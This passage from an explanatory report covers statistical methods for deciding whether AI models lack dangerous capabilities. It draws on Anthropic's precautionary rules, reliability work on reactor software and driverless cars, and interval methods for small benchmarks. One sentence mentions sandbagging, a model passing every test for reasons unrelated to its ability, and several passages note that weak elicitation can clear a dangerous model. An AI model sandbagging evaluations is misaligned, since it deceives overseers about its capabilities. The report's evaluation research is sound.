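If q is 77%, as in the five-task example, the average delay is 2.4 months when testing every three months and 4.8 months when testing every six. If q is only 50%, the delays are 4.5 and 9 months. The actual delays will be shorter if the model keeps improving, because the capability then becomes easier to detect, and longer if every test uses the same poor scaffold, because a test that missed the capability once will probably miss it again.

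### Treating uncertainty as a positive result

Version 2.2 also had a rule for inconclusive tests. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model needed the ASL-4 ones. Anthropic expected that models might spend a substantial period neither demonstrably close to the threshold nor clearly below it.

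In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. OpenAI took a similar position in August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had Critical cyber capability, a level defined in OpenAI's safety framework. In September it designated the model Critical.

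The Astra case illustrates the main argument for the rule, which is that a developer who waits for a positive finding before adding safeguards goes without them while the evidence comes in, when uncertainty is greatest. But one case in which a positive finding followed doesn't show how often the rule is right. The Opus 4 decision doesn't show this either, because Anthropic made it without determining whether the model had crossed the capability threshold.

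Anthropic has since weakened its commitment. Version 3.4 recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument that their models will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow its recommendations unilaterally. It still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. If it has a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it also commits to delaying development until it can make that strong argument about risk.

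### False alarms and false clearances

The rule's error rates depend on how much evidence is needed to rule a capability out. Version 2.2 called for "strong evidence" but set no confidence level, so it leaves those rates undetermined. They can be calculated for a hypothetical case in which a model is dangerous if it succeeds at 10% or more of the proxy tasks, and evaluators clear it only when the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is below 10%.

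With 20 tasks they can never clear a model, because even if it fails all 20, the upper bound on its success rate is 13.9%, which is too high. With 29 tasks they can clear a model that fails every one, and with 100 tasks they can clear one that succeeds on up to four. The table shows how often they would treat a model as dangerous.

| True success rate | 20 tasks | 29 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
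| 1% | 100% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 100% | 44% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 77% | 56% |
| 10% (dangerous) | 100% | 95% | 98% |

Under this rule, sparse testing mainly produces false alarms, so developers have a good reason to run more tests. A rule that presumed safety would reward them for running fewer.

However, the protection against false clearance depends on good elicitation. If a poor scaffold halves the measured success rate, a model with a true rate of 10% performs like one at 5%. Evaluators would then clear this dangerous model 23% of the time with 29 tasks and 44% with 100. Adding tasks makes the mistake more likely because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong success rate. Anthropic's separate requirement to match a realistic attacker's elicitation is therefore as important as the presumption of danger.

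False alarms also do harm. If the model is below the capability threshold, customers and researchers lose useful answers and the company loses time, with little reduction in risk. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require about 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. If it could not implement the full safeguards immediately, its interim options included blocking some of the model's responses or switching users to a less capable model in a particular field. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until it met the security standard.

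A developer can mostly reverse the harm from unnecessary precautions by relaxing its safeguards when better evidence arrives, but it cannot recall stolen weights. If a missed danger would do 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. This favours the rule for the most serious risks, at least where the safeguards are effective and affordable.

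The rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. Once Anthropic treated a model as over one threshold, it had to show that the model was below the next. For weapons, that meant showing that the model could not substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams. A model's failure on a task that would challenge a novice is good evidence that it is below this higher threshold. Once models pass such tasks, evaluators need much harder tests, and they may have very few.

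## Protection software and driverless cars: conservative claims from failure-free tests

Nuclear engineers had to deal with sparse evidence well before AI developers did. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Engineers call each time it has to act a demand, and they state the system's reliability as a probability of failure on demand. That probability has to be very small, but assessors can rarely be certain that it is, so they have often claimed less reliability than the evidence seemed to support. Researchers at City University in London worked out when this habit is justified, then developed a form of Bayesian updating that doesn't need a complete prior.

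### How doubt adds to the failure probability

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who will say only that, with confidence 1 − x, a system's probability of failure on demand is at most y. They then find the highest probability of failure on the next demand that is consistent with this statement.

With probability 1 − x the expert is right, and the failure probability is at worst exactly y. With probability x the expert is wrong, and it could be anything above y. The worst possibility is 1, a system that is certain to fail. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

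(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

An expert who is 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 1% therefore has to accept a probability of up to 5.95% that the next demand fails, mostly because of the remaining 5% doubt about that bound.

Suppose a safety case needs a failure probability of 10^-3, and the expert supports it by arguing for the stronger figure of 10^-4. Setting x + y − xy to 10^-3 with y at 10^-4 gives x ≈ 0.0009, so the expert needs about 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure. Improving that figure further hardly helps, because even an expert who believes the system is perfect needs 99.9% confidence in its perfection. For a target of 10^-5, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

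*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of engineers' informal reasoning. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 10^-5 concludes that it is reasonable to be certain that it is below 10^-3. The worst case consistent with the expert's belief is a failure probability of about 10^-2, ten times higher than the bound that was meant to be cautious.

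The bound also converts a confidence discount into a safety margin. For the AI system that failed 20 tasks, the uniform prior gave a 95% credible bound of 13.3% on its success rate. If the remaining 5% covers the possibility that the tests were worthless, the worst-case probability of success on the next attempt is 17.6%. Cutting the confidence to 80% raises this to 30.6%, equivalent to adding a safety margin of 13 percentage points.

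### Claiming a lower integrity level

The safety standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only occasionally, SIL 1 means an average failure probability between 10^-2 and 10^-1, and each higher level is ten times stricter. As a rule of thumb, assessors often claim one level lower than the evidence suggests. The bound gives the confidence an expert would need in the original level for the lower claim to be safe in the worst case.

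| Level the expert believes in | Level claimed | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | SIL 1 | 90.9% |
| SIL 3 | SIL 2 | 99.1% |
| SIL 4 | SIL 3 | 99.91% |
| SIL 3 | SIL 1 | 90.1% |
| SIL 4 | SIL 2 | 99.0% |

The confidence needed depends almost entirely on the level claimed, and very little on the number of levels dropped. A one-level discount therefore requires modest confidence when the claim is SIL 1 and extreme confidence when it is SIL 3. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest dropping two or more levels when a claim rests mainly on expert judgement and evidence that the developer followed a good process. For an expert who believes in SIL 3, dropping two levels instead of one reduces the confidence needed from 99.1% to 90.1%.

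These figures assume that if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. Bloomfield and colleagues also modelled milder doubt with a skewed curve that peaks at 0.003, inside the SIL 2 range, and has a long tail of worse values. On that curve, the average failure probability moves into the SIL 1 range once confidence in SIL 2 falls below about 67%. At 50% confidence the average is about 0.018, which a one-level discount covers, whereas the worst-case bound is 0.505. Whether the discount is large enough thus depends on how bad the system might be if the expert is wrong, which the rule of thumb doesn't take into account.

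In a small experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2 or better, but their average failure probability was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. The worst-case bound for 90% confidence is 0.109, which is just too high for SIL 1.

The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain in the early 1990s involved a discount of this kind. The software in its primary protection system was supposed to have a failure probability no worse than 10^-4, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 10^-3 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker claim for the software. After the reactor was licensed,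 extensive testing under realistic conditions supported 10^-3 with high confidence.

Tests later confirmed the 10^-3 claim for Sizewell B, but the case only weakly supports the discount, which was made before those tests. Bishop and colleagues point out that it was never clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. The discount was also feasible only because the rest of the plant could tolerate a less reliable system.

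### Backup claims

An assessor can greatly lower the worst case by showing a limit on the system's failure probability if the main claim is wrong. Lorenzo Strigini, another of the City researchers, calls the arguments for such a limit "backup" arguments. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10^-4. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is then about 10%. If she can also show that the failure probability is at most 1% even when the main claim is false, the worst case falls to 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.11%. Without that limit, strengthening the main claim from 10^-4 to 10^-6 at the same confidence would leave the worst case at about 10%.

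The backup claim needs its own evidence, and doubt about it raises the worst-case figure. If the assessor is only 99% sure of the 1% limit, that figure nearly doubles, to 0.21%.

Strigini (2025) notes that a backup claim limits the risk at the start but later stops helping. In this example, that happens after about 100 demands without a failure, when the record has made failure probabilities above 1% implausible. By contrast, a stronger main claim helps "only in the long run" (Strigini, 2023). When the test record is short, the backup claim is usually more worth pursuing.

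### What a few failure-free tests add

Bishop and colleagues call their bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. A single success rules out a system that is certain to fail, so the worst case then has the doubt x at a failure probability below 1. That failure probability falls as successes accumulate. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand for an expert who believes beforehand that the failure probability is at most 0.05%.

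| Demands without a failure | Expert 90% confident | Expert 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

Ten demands without a failure reduce the first expert's worst case by a factor of more than 20. Without the prior belief, ten successes would be very weak evidence about a system this reliable. Tests alone would need about 4,600 demands without a failure to establish a probability of failure on demand of at most 10^-3 with 99% confidence. The short run of tests works here because it only has to rule out gross failure, while the prior belief supports the rest of the claim.

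The worst case never falls below 0.05%, however many successes follow, because the expert did not say how far below that figure the true value might lie. The calculation therefore puts all of the favourable belief exactly at 0.05%. This limit no longer applies if the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. If the 90% includes a 50% chance of perfection, the worst case after 1,000 demands is 0.019% instead of 0.054%. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend a belief that very simple software with formal proofs is perfect than a belief that complex software fails extremely rarely.

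### Conservative Bayesian inference

The method behind that table is called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result. The researchers object to the usual practice of choosing a convenient curve, such as a Beta distribution, because its shape adds beliefs that nobody has justified. When the data contain few or no failures, those extra beliefs can strongly affect the conclusion.

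Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. They asked how confident an assessor could be that the failure probability p is below a required bound b. The assessor's only substantial belief is a prior confidence θ that p is at most ε, an engineering goal stricter than b.

After n tests without a failure, the worst case follows in three steps:

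1. A system with failure probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is smaller for larger p.
2. The favourable belief θ covers values of p from 0 to ε. It gets the least support from the tests if all of it sits at ε, where the chance of passing is (1 − ε)^n.
3. The remaining 1 − θ does most damage if p breaks the bound and the system is still as likely as possible to pass. That puts it just above b, where the chance of passing is almost (1 − b)^n.

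Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest posterior confidence that p is within the bound:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With a goal ε of 1%, a required bound b of 5% and n = 50 tests without a failure, (1 − ε)^n is 0.605 and (1 − b)^n is 0.077. A prior confidence of 90% rises to 98.6%, and one of 50% rises to 88.7%.

| Tests without a failure | θ = 90% | θ = 50% | θ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
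| 20 | 95.4% | 69.5% | 20.2% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 88.7% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 87.3% |

The three assessors need 19, 72 and 125 tests to reach 95%, while the method without a prior needs 59. The conservative calculation can therefore require more or fewer tests than the method without a prior, because it is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor has not specified and uses the assessor's θ as given.

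### Miles on the road

A widely cited RAND Corporation study used the method without a prior to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a driverless car would have to travel 275 million miles without a death.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a company whose goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. The company needs 69 million test miles if its prior confidence that the car meets the goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. The formula gives the same answer as RAND's method when prior confidence is about 50%.

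The reduction of 206 million miles comes entirely from the 90% prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company could justify such a prior if the car has a separate safety system, such as one that stops it. That system can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The company would then check what fraction of systems verified in the same way had later proved free of dangerous faults. This is a reasonable way to set a prior, but it makes the historical record as important as the road test. Even the lower mileage was far more than the roughly 20 million autonomous miles that Waymo, a leading developer, had driven on public roads by 2020.

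As before, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. Deaths during testing greatly increase the number of miles the method requires. In another example, Zhao and colleagues suppose that 43 people die and the company wants to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. RAND's method requires 5 billion miles, and the conservative method, with 90% prior confidence, requires 79 billion.

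Much of that gap depends on the lowest death rate that is physically possible, which the assessor must also state but which had no practical effect in the earlier example. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10^-15 per mile. When the data include deaths, the worst-case prior puts the favourable belief at this minimum, where 43 deaths would be almost impossible. Raising the minimum to 10^-12 cuts the requirement from 79 billion miles to about 45 billion. An assessor who used the 79 billion figure in a real decision would have to defend a minimum rate that hardly anyone could estimate.

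### Conservative for which claim?

The worst-case prior for one question can be optimistic for another. Take the assessor who is 90% confident, before any tests, that p is at most 1%. For the question of whether p is below 5%, the worst case puts the remaining 10% of her probability just above 5%. Using the same prior to estimate the chance of failure on the next test would give 1.4%. The worst case for that question, before testing, puts the 10% at certain failure and gives 10.9%. After 50 successes the two estimates are about 1.06% and 1.08%, so using the wrong prior matters most when there are few tests.

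Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for a third quantity, the chance that a system will complete its next m demands without failing. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and gives a probability for each. Every prior consistent with those figures leads to a Bayesian calculation, and these calculations are the "collection" in the title. The paper's theorem identifies the calculation that gives the lowest chance, including when some of the tests failed.

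An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be about 99% sure of surviving the next 46. An assessor who states only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals of the failure probability needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the intervals begin and end. In the version that requires 47,000, both assessors initially see only about a 0.01% chance that the failure probability is below 10^-4. The uniform prior spreads the remaining probability evenly, but the conservative calculation can put nearly all of it on the single least favorable value.

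This tenfold gap measures how much of the first assessor's conclusion came from the smooth shape of her prior. It doesn't show that 4,602 demands are too few, because an assessor with good reasons for a smoother prior could state more intervals, and the two answers converge as the intervals become finer.

### When the tests are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace this assumption with a model in which each result can depend on the previous one. Its two parameters are the failure probability and λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals the failure probability, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test, so a thousand successes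 are no more informative than one.

Salako and Zhao follow three assessors with different priors, each of whom allows a 5% chance that results cluster in this way. At first, their worst-case confidence that the failure probability is below 10^-4 rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests. It then rises more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. After a long enough run of successes, the most plausible explanation under the worst-case prior is that the tests could not have revealed a failure. They may have been too easy to be representative, or the program that checks the answers may have been faulty.

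This happens for any clustering doubt above zero, but later when the doubt is smaller. The opposite doubt, that failures tend to alternate with successes, has no visible effect. The eventual fall to zero occurs partly because none of the priors gives any probability to a perfect system. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the conservative and ordinary answers agree much better once the assessor allows for perfection. Some of the testing budget should go to checking the tests, since more successes of the same kind eventually stop adding confidence.

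### Evidence from an earlier version

Companies change their systems during testing, and results from the old version don't strictly apply to the new one. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same mathematics applies when a car moves to a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show it is as safe as a human driver. The table shows how many more miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

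| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the company would need more miles than the 69 million required of a new car with no predecessor, because the 69 million figure assumes 90% confidence that the new car meets its engineering goal. In this calculation the assessor has stated only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, then in the worst case the old results and the comparison together support no confidence.

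*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines where φ might come from. A developer may have fixed known faults, though fixes sometimes introduce new ones, or added an independent monitor, which should only be able to reduce failures. Or the earlier results may come from a stress test, in which a larger share of the situations are difficult for the system than in real use. If each type of situation is otherwise unchanged, the system should fail less often in use than in the test.

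They also find that too much success with the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In their driving examples, with φ at 95%, the benefit peaks at around 500 million miles. Beyond that, the old version's record is so good that near-perfection explains it better than meeting the engineering goal does. The stated beliefs allow the new version to be bad precisely when the old one is near-perfect, so the worst case becomes a near-perfect old version followed by a bad new one. An assessor who finds this absurd can rule it out by stating a further belief, but then has to justify that belief.

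### Reading "failure" as success at a dangerous task

The mathematics carries over to an inability argument with little change. A demand becomes an attempt at a dangerous task, the failure probability becomes the model's success rate, and a run without failures becomes a null result. The doubt x becomes the probability assigned to a model that is certain to succeed. This assumption is less far-fetched than it sounds, because better scaffolding greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in Project Naptime.

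A reactor's protection system faces few demands, but a person misusing a model can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. Where one success is enough to do harm, confidence that the success rate is below 5% therefore gives little assurance. The assessor needs a bound on the probability of no successes in m attempts, which Salako and Muhammad provide.

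The engineers also assume that the tests are representative of real use and that someone reliably recognises every failure. Careful reading of the model's outputs can largely ensure that failures are recognised. Making the tests representative is much harder, because attackers choose their own tasks and prompts. The stress-test argument is a partial substitute. If evaluators give the model easier tasks, better tools and more help than any attacker could, its success rate in the test should be at least as high as in misuse. Anthropic's policy called for the same comparison with a realistic attacker. The argument fails if attackers find a method that the evaluators missed.

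An assessor can seldom be confident that a new AI model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, because new models are usually more capable. Evidence from a predecessor is therefore usually less useful for AI than for protection software, where the new version is often more reliable than the old. Arguing from a stronger version of a model to a weaker one works better. A developer might fine-tune a model for the dangerous task, find that it still fails, and use that result as evidence about the version it releases.

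Suppose the fine-tuned version fails all 50 tasks, the developer has 90% prior confidence that its success rate is at most 1%, and the required bound is 5%. If the developer is 95% confident that the released version is no more capable, the worst-case confidence that the released version meets the bound is 90%, compared with 98.6% for the fine-tuned version. With 200 failed tasks, confidence in the released version drops to 69%, for the same reason that too many safe miles lowered confidence in the driverless car. More tests on the fine-tuned version cannot remove the doubt about whether the two versions are comparable.

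It is also less safe to assume that AI tests are independent, because they can all share one fault. A sandbagging model behaves much like Salako and Zhao's system with λ = 1, passing every test for a reason unrelated to its ability.

θ is the hardest input to replace. Safety engineers can sometimes base it on a simple design, formal proofs and the long record of similar systems in use. AI developers have little comparable evidence. A very weak model could plausibly have no chance of success, which corresponds to perfection in the engineering case, but that belief is hardest to defend for the most capable models. A useful record would show how often models that evaluators had judged incapable proved capable after other people worked on them. METR's informal comparison of its forecasts with what the public later got out of GPT-4 is a small start. Without such a record, θ is largely a matter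 of judgement, and in the worked example lowering it from 90% to 50% raises the number of failed tasks needed from 19 to 72.

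## Small language-model benchmarks: which intervals hold up

Most evaluators never state a prior. They report a score with an error bar, which they usually calculate from the standard error:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n)

Here n is the number of test items, and the interval should contain the true success rate 95% of the time. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With few items, that approximation is poor. The formula also estimates the spread of results from the observed score, so if every answer is wrong or every answer is right, the calculated spread is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, 0% or 100%. Even three failures in three tasks would give an interval of exactly 0%, wrongly implying no uncertainty.

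Small benchmarks are common because good test items are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. On a 20-question test of tool use, some of the standard-error intervals had zero width, and others went below 0% or above 100%.

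The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the spread separately for each possible true rate, then keeping the rates that would make the observed score unsurprising. The exact interval and the Bayesian interval from a uniform prior don't collapse either. For 20 tasks, the 95% intervals are:

| Successes | Standard error | Wilson | Uniform prior | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
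| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 10 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 29.8% to 70.2% | 27.2% to 72.8% |

These intervals allow a 2.5% error at each end, so their upper limits are higher than the one-sided bounds of 13.3% and 13.9% given earlier for 20 failures. The methods nearly agree when the model succeeds half the time. They differ most when the success rate is near zero, which is the range that matters for an inability argument.

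### How often the intervals contain the truth

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Measuring it requires knowing that value, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated their data. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%, and for each one they generated 200 sets of results at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the nominal 95% standard-error interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was worse with fewer items. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

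*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used a harder set of cases to choose the default methods for the software package evalstats. Arawjo fixed 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten points of either end, and simulated 2,000 sets of results for each combination of pass rate and sample size. He also drew small random samples from real benchmark results, treating the model's score on the full benchmark as the true value.

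| Method | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real, 15 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 69.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

The bootstrap resamples the observed results many times and measures how much the average varies. Resampling 15 failures can only give 15 failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the standard-error interval, even though a model with a 2% success rate would fail all 15 tasks 74% of the time. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, with a prior that puts extra weight on success rates near 0 and 100%.

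The simulated figure of 69% depends heavily on how many extreme pass rates Arawjo included. The bootstrap did better on the real benchmarks, probably because fewer of their scores were extreme. But a dangerous-capability test is usually meant to detect low success rates, so the simulated figure may be the better guide for a safety case. At its worst combination of pass rate and sample size, the bootstrap interval covered the true value only 16.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the Wilson interval in its own worst case.

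The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues favoured the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval used as its prior. When they also tried accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though the problem shrank quickly with more data. These checks don't cover the very low success rates that may matter when a success is rare but dangerous.

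Suppose the true success rate is 1% and there are 20 tasks. The model fails all of them 82% of the time, and the standard-error interval then misses the true rate because its upper limit is zero, so its coverage is only 18%. The uniform-prior interval covers the true rate 82% of the time. It misses whenever the model succeeds at least once, because one success raises its lower limit to 1.2%. The Wilson interval covers the true rate 98% of the time.

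These misses reduce coverage equally, but they have different consequences for safety. The standard-error interval misses by understating what the model can do, and the uniform-prior interval by overstating it. An assessor of an inability argument should therefore check how often the upper limit falls below the true value, and give much less weight to cases where the lower limit is above it.

### Partial pooling

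Both sets of simulations discussed so far treat items as independent. But evaluation data are usually nested, as *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes. Repeated runs belong to an item, items to a task, and tasks to a broader capability. Ten runs on each of 200 items are therefore not 2,000 independent tests.

A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each level its own success rate and estimates how much the rates vary within the level above. It estimates each task's rate partly from that task's results and partly from those of the other tasks, which is called partial pooling. HiBayES, a framework that Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025, applies such models to AI evaluations.

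Bowyer and colleagues tested a two-level version, in which questions came in clusters, like several questions about one passage. Only the Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at all sample sizes. A standard-error interval with a correction for clustering still failed on small samples. In their model, if the average success rate across tasks is θ, a task with s successes in n runs has an estimated rate of:

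(d × θ + s) / (d + n)

The number d measures how alike the tasks are. It acts like d extra runs at the average rate, so pooling has the most effect when the tasks are similar and the dangerous task has few runs. Suppose the average rate is 5%, d is 20, and the dangerous task has five runs. The table compares the pooled estimates with those from a uniform prior and the task's own results.

| Successes in 5 runs | Estimate alone | 95% upper bound alone | Pooled estimate | 95% upper bound, pooled |
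|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 39% | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 57% | 85% | 16% | 29% |

In the first row, pooling makes a nearly useless result fairly informative. This is legitimate if the other tasks need much the same skills and the model does about equally badly on all of them. In the second row, the model may have a skill that the other tasks don't exercise. If its true rate is 60%, the pooled upper bound is only half that, and an assessor could clear a dangerous model because it did badly on the other tasks.

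The example fixes θ and d to keep the arithmetic simple. A full model estimates both, and an outlying task weakens the pooling by making the tasks look less alike, but one outlier among many ordinary tasks may not weaken it much. Pooling can also err in the other direction. If the other tasks average a 50% rate, a task with five failures gets a pooled estimate of 40%.

Pilditch recommends separate groups for factors that may affect performance, such as the model, the task and its difficulty. For a safety case, it is also sensible to calculate the dangerous task's upper bound with and without pooling. If only the pooled bound is below the capability threshold, the inability argument depends on the claim that the tasks are alike, and the developer should defend that claim explicitly.

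Evaluators can also use results from other models. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often six OpenAI models answered each of 50 questions, then used Bayes' theorem to place new models among them. They placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1, and got the same placement with as few as 20 questions. With ten or fewer, no placement had a probability above 50%. In a safety case, this method could support a claim that a new model is weaker than one already known to be safe, provided the questions test the dangerous skill.

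### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Pilditch, who works at AISI, uses a hierarchical model to decide when to stop testing. His package, optstop, recalculates a 97% credible interval as results arrive and stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was five percentage points in his main experiment. It can also stop when further runs are barely narrowing the interval. It applies separate limits to repeated runs of an item and to the whole group of items.

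He tried this in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. The settings covered pass/fail scores, ratings and continuous scores at low, middling and high performance. In each setting he completed all the runs, then compared the full result with the one optstop would have reached by stopping early. Early stopping would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. For pass/fail scores, the most relevant kind here, the average saving was 73%. Early stopping can save less on a test with fewer items or runs.

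METR's protocol required a correction for stopping early, but optstop makes none. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't alter it. Coverage can still be poor, because the stopping rule guarantees only that the interval is narrow. In a separate simulation, Pilditch found that nominal 94% intervals from the pass/fail model contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

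This matters most when successes are rare, because a run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. In a simple model with a uniform prior and no hierarchy, the ordinary rule would stop after 68 straight failures and the stricter one after 348. A language model with a 1% success rate has a 50% chance of failing 68 times in a row, but only a 3% chance of failing 348 times in a row.

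The nine settings didn't test this safeguard, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5%. The headline savings are therefore poor evidence of how much testing a developer could skip when the model has never succeeded. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

### Tasks an agent almost never completes

Even 348 runs reveal little about a task that an agent completes once in 10,000 attempts. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such low success rates from far fewer runs.

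The milestone method splits a task into stages, estimates the chance of passing each one, and multiplies the results. If an agent gets stuck, the evaluators give it a correct solution to that stage and test it on the next. An agent that passes each of four stages one time in ten would have an estimated success rate of one in 10,000. Running 100 attempts at each stage would be enough to see about ten successes per stage.

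In the expert best-of-N method, the agent proposes N next steps and a human expert picks the best. The evaluators then reduce the estimated success rate to account for this help. In the simplest version, they divide it by N each time the expert picks.

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), on tasks where they could also estimate the success rate directly. Both gave less variable estimates than counting successes, but both were biased low. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, and the expert method underestimated it more severely, on every task.

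For example, suppose an agent understands a four-stage task in half of its runs. It passes each stage 90% of the time in those runs and 10% of the time in the others. Its average pass rate at each stage is 50%, so the milestone estimate is 0.5^4, or 6%. Its true success rate is 33%, because the runs that pass one stage tend to pass the others. An agent may also find a route that skips a milestone. For the expert method, suppose five of every ten proposed steps would have worked. Dividing by ten treats the agent as if it would have found a workable step 10% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Over three steps, the estimate is one in 1,000 and the true success rate is one in eight.

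This bias is dangerous for an inability argument because it understates the agent's capability. A high estimate from either method is a good reason to reject the argument, but a low one is weak support for it. The milestones are still useful for identifying the stage at which the agent fails.

### What coverage leaves out

A coverage experiment compares an interval with a value its designer has defined as true. Bowyer and colleagues used the accuracy that generated their simulated answers, and Arawjo's real-data test used the score on the full benchmark. Arawjo notes that a benchmark score can be an imperfect guide to underlying performance. Neither experiment measured what the same model could do on other tasks, or with better prompts and tools.

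The grading can also be wrong. Many evaluators use a language model as the judge and check how often it agrees with people. Arawjo simulated biased judges and found that statistical tests on their raw scores could show differences between systems where none existed. On five-point ratings, the risk of such false findings was highest when several measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". For pass/fail grades, closer agreement reduced the false findings but did not eliminate them. He proposes having people grade a random sample and using their grades to correct the rest, which addresses the judge's bias but not poor elicitation.

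A correctly calculated interval can still mislead when the run is faulty, as with the GPT-5.4 run described earlier. A Wilson interval around that run's reported accuracy of 0.3% on 2,189 questions would have an upper bound below 0.7%, yet the model scored 81.4% with a higher token limit.

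## A clean red-team result: how far it can move belief

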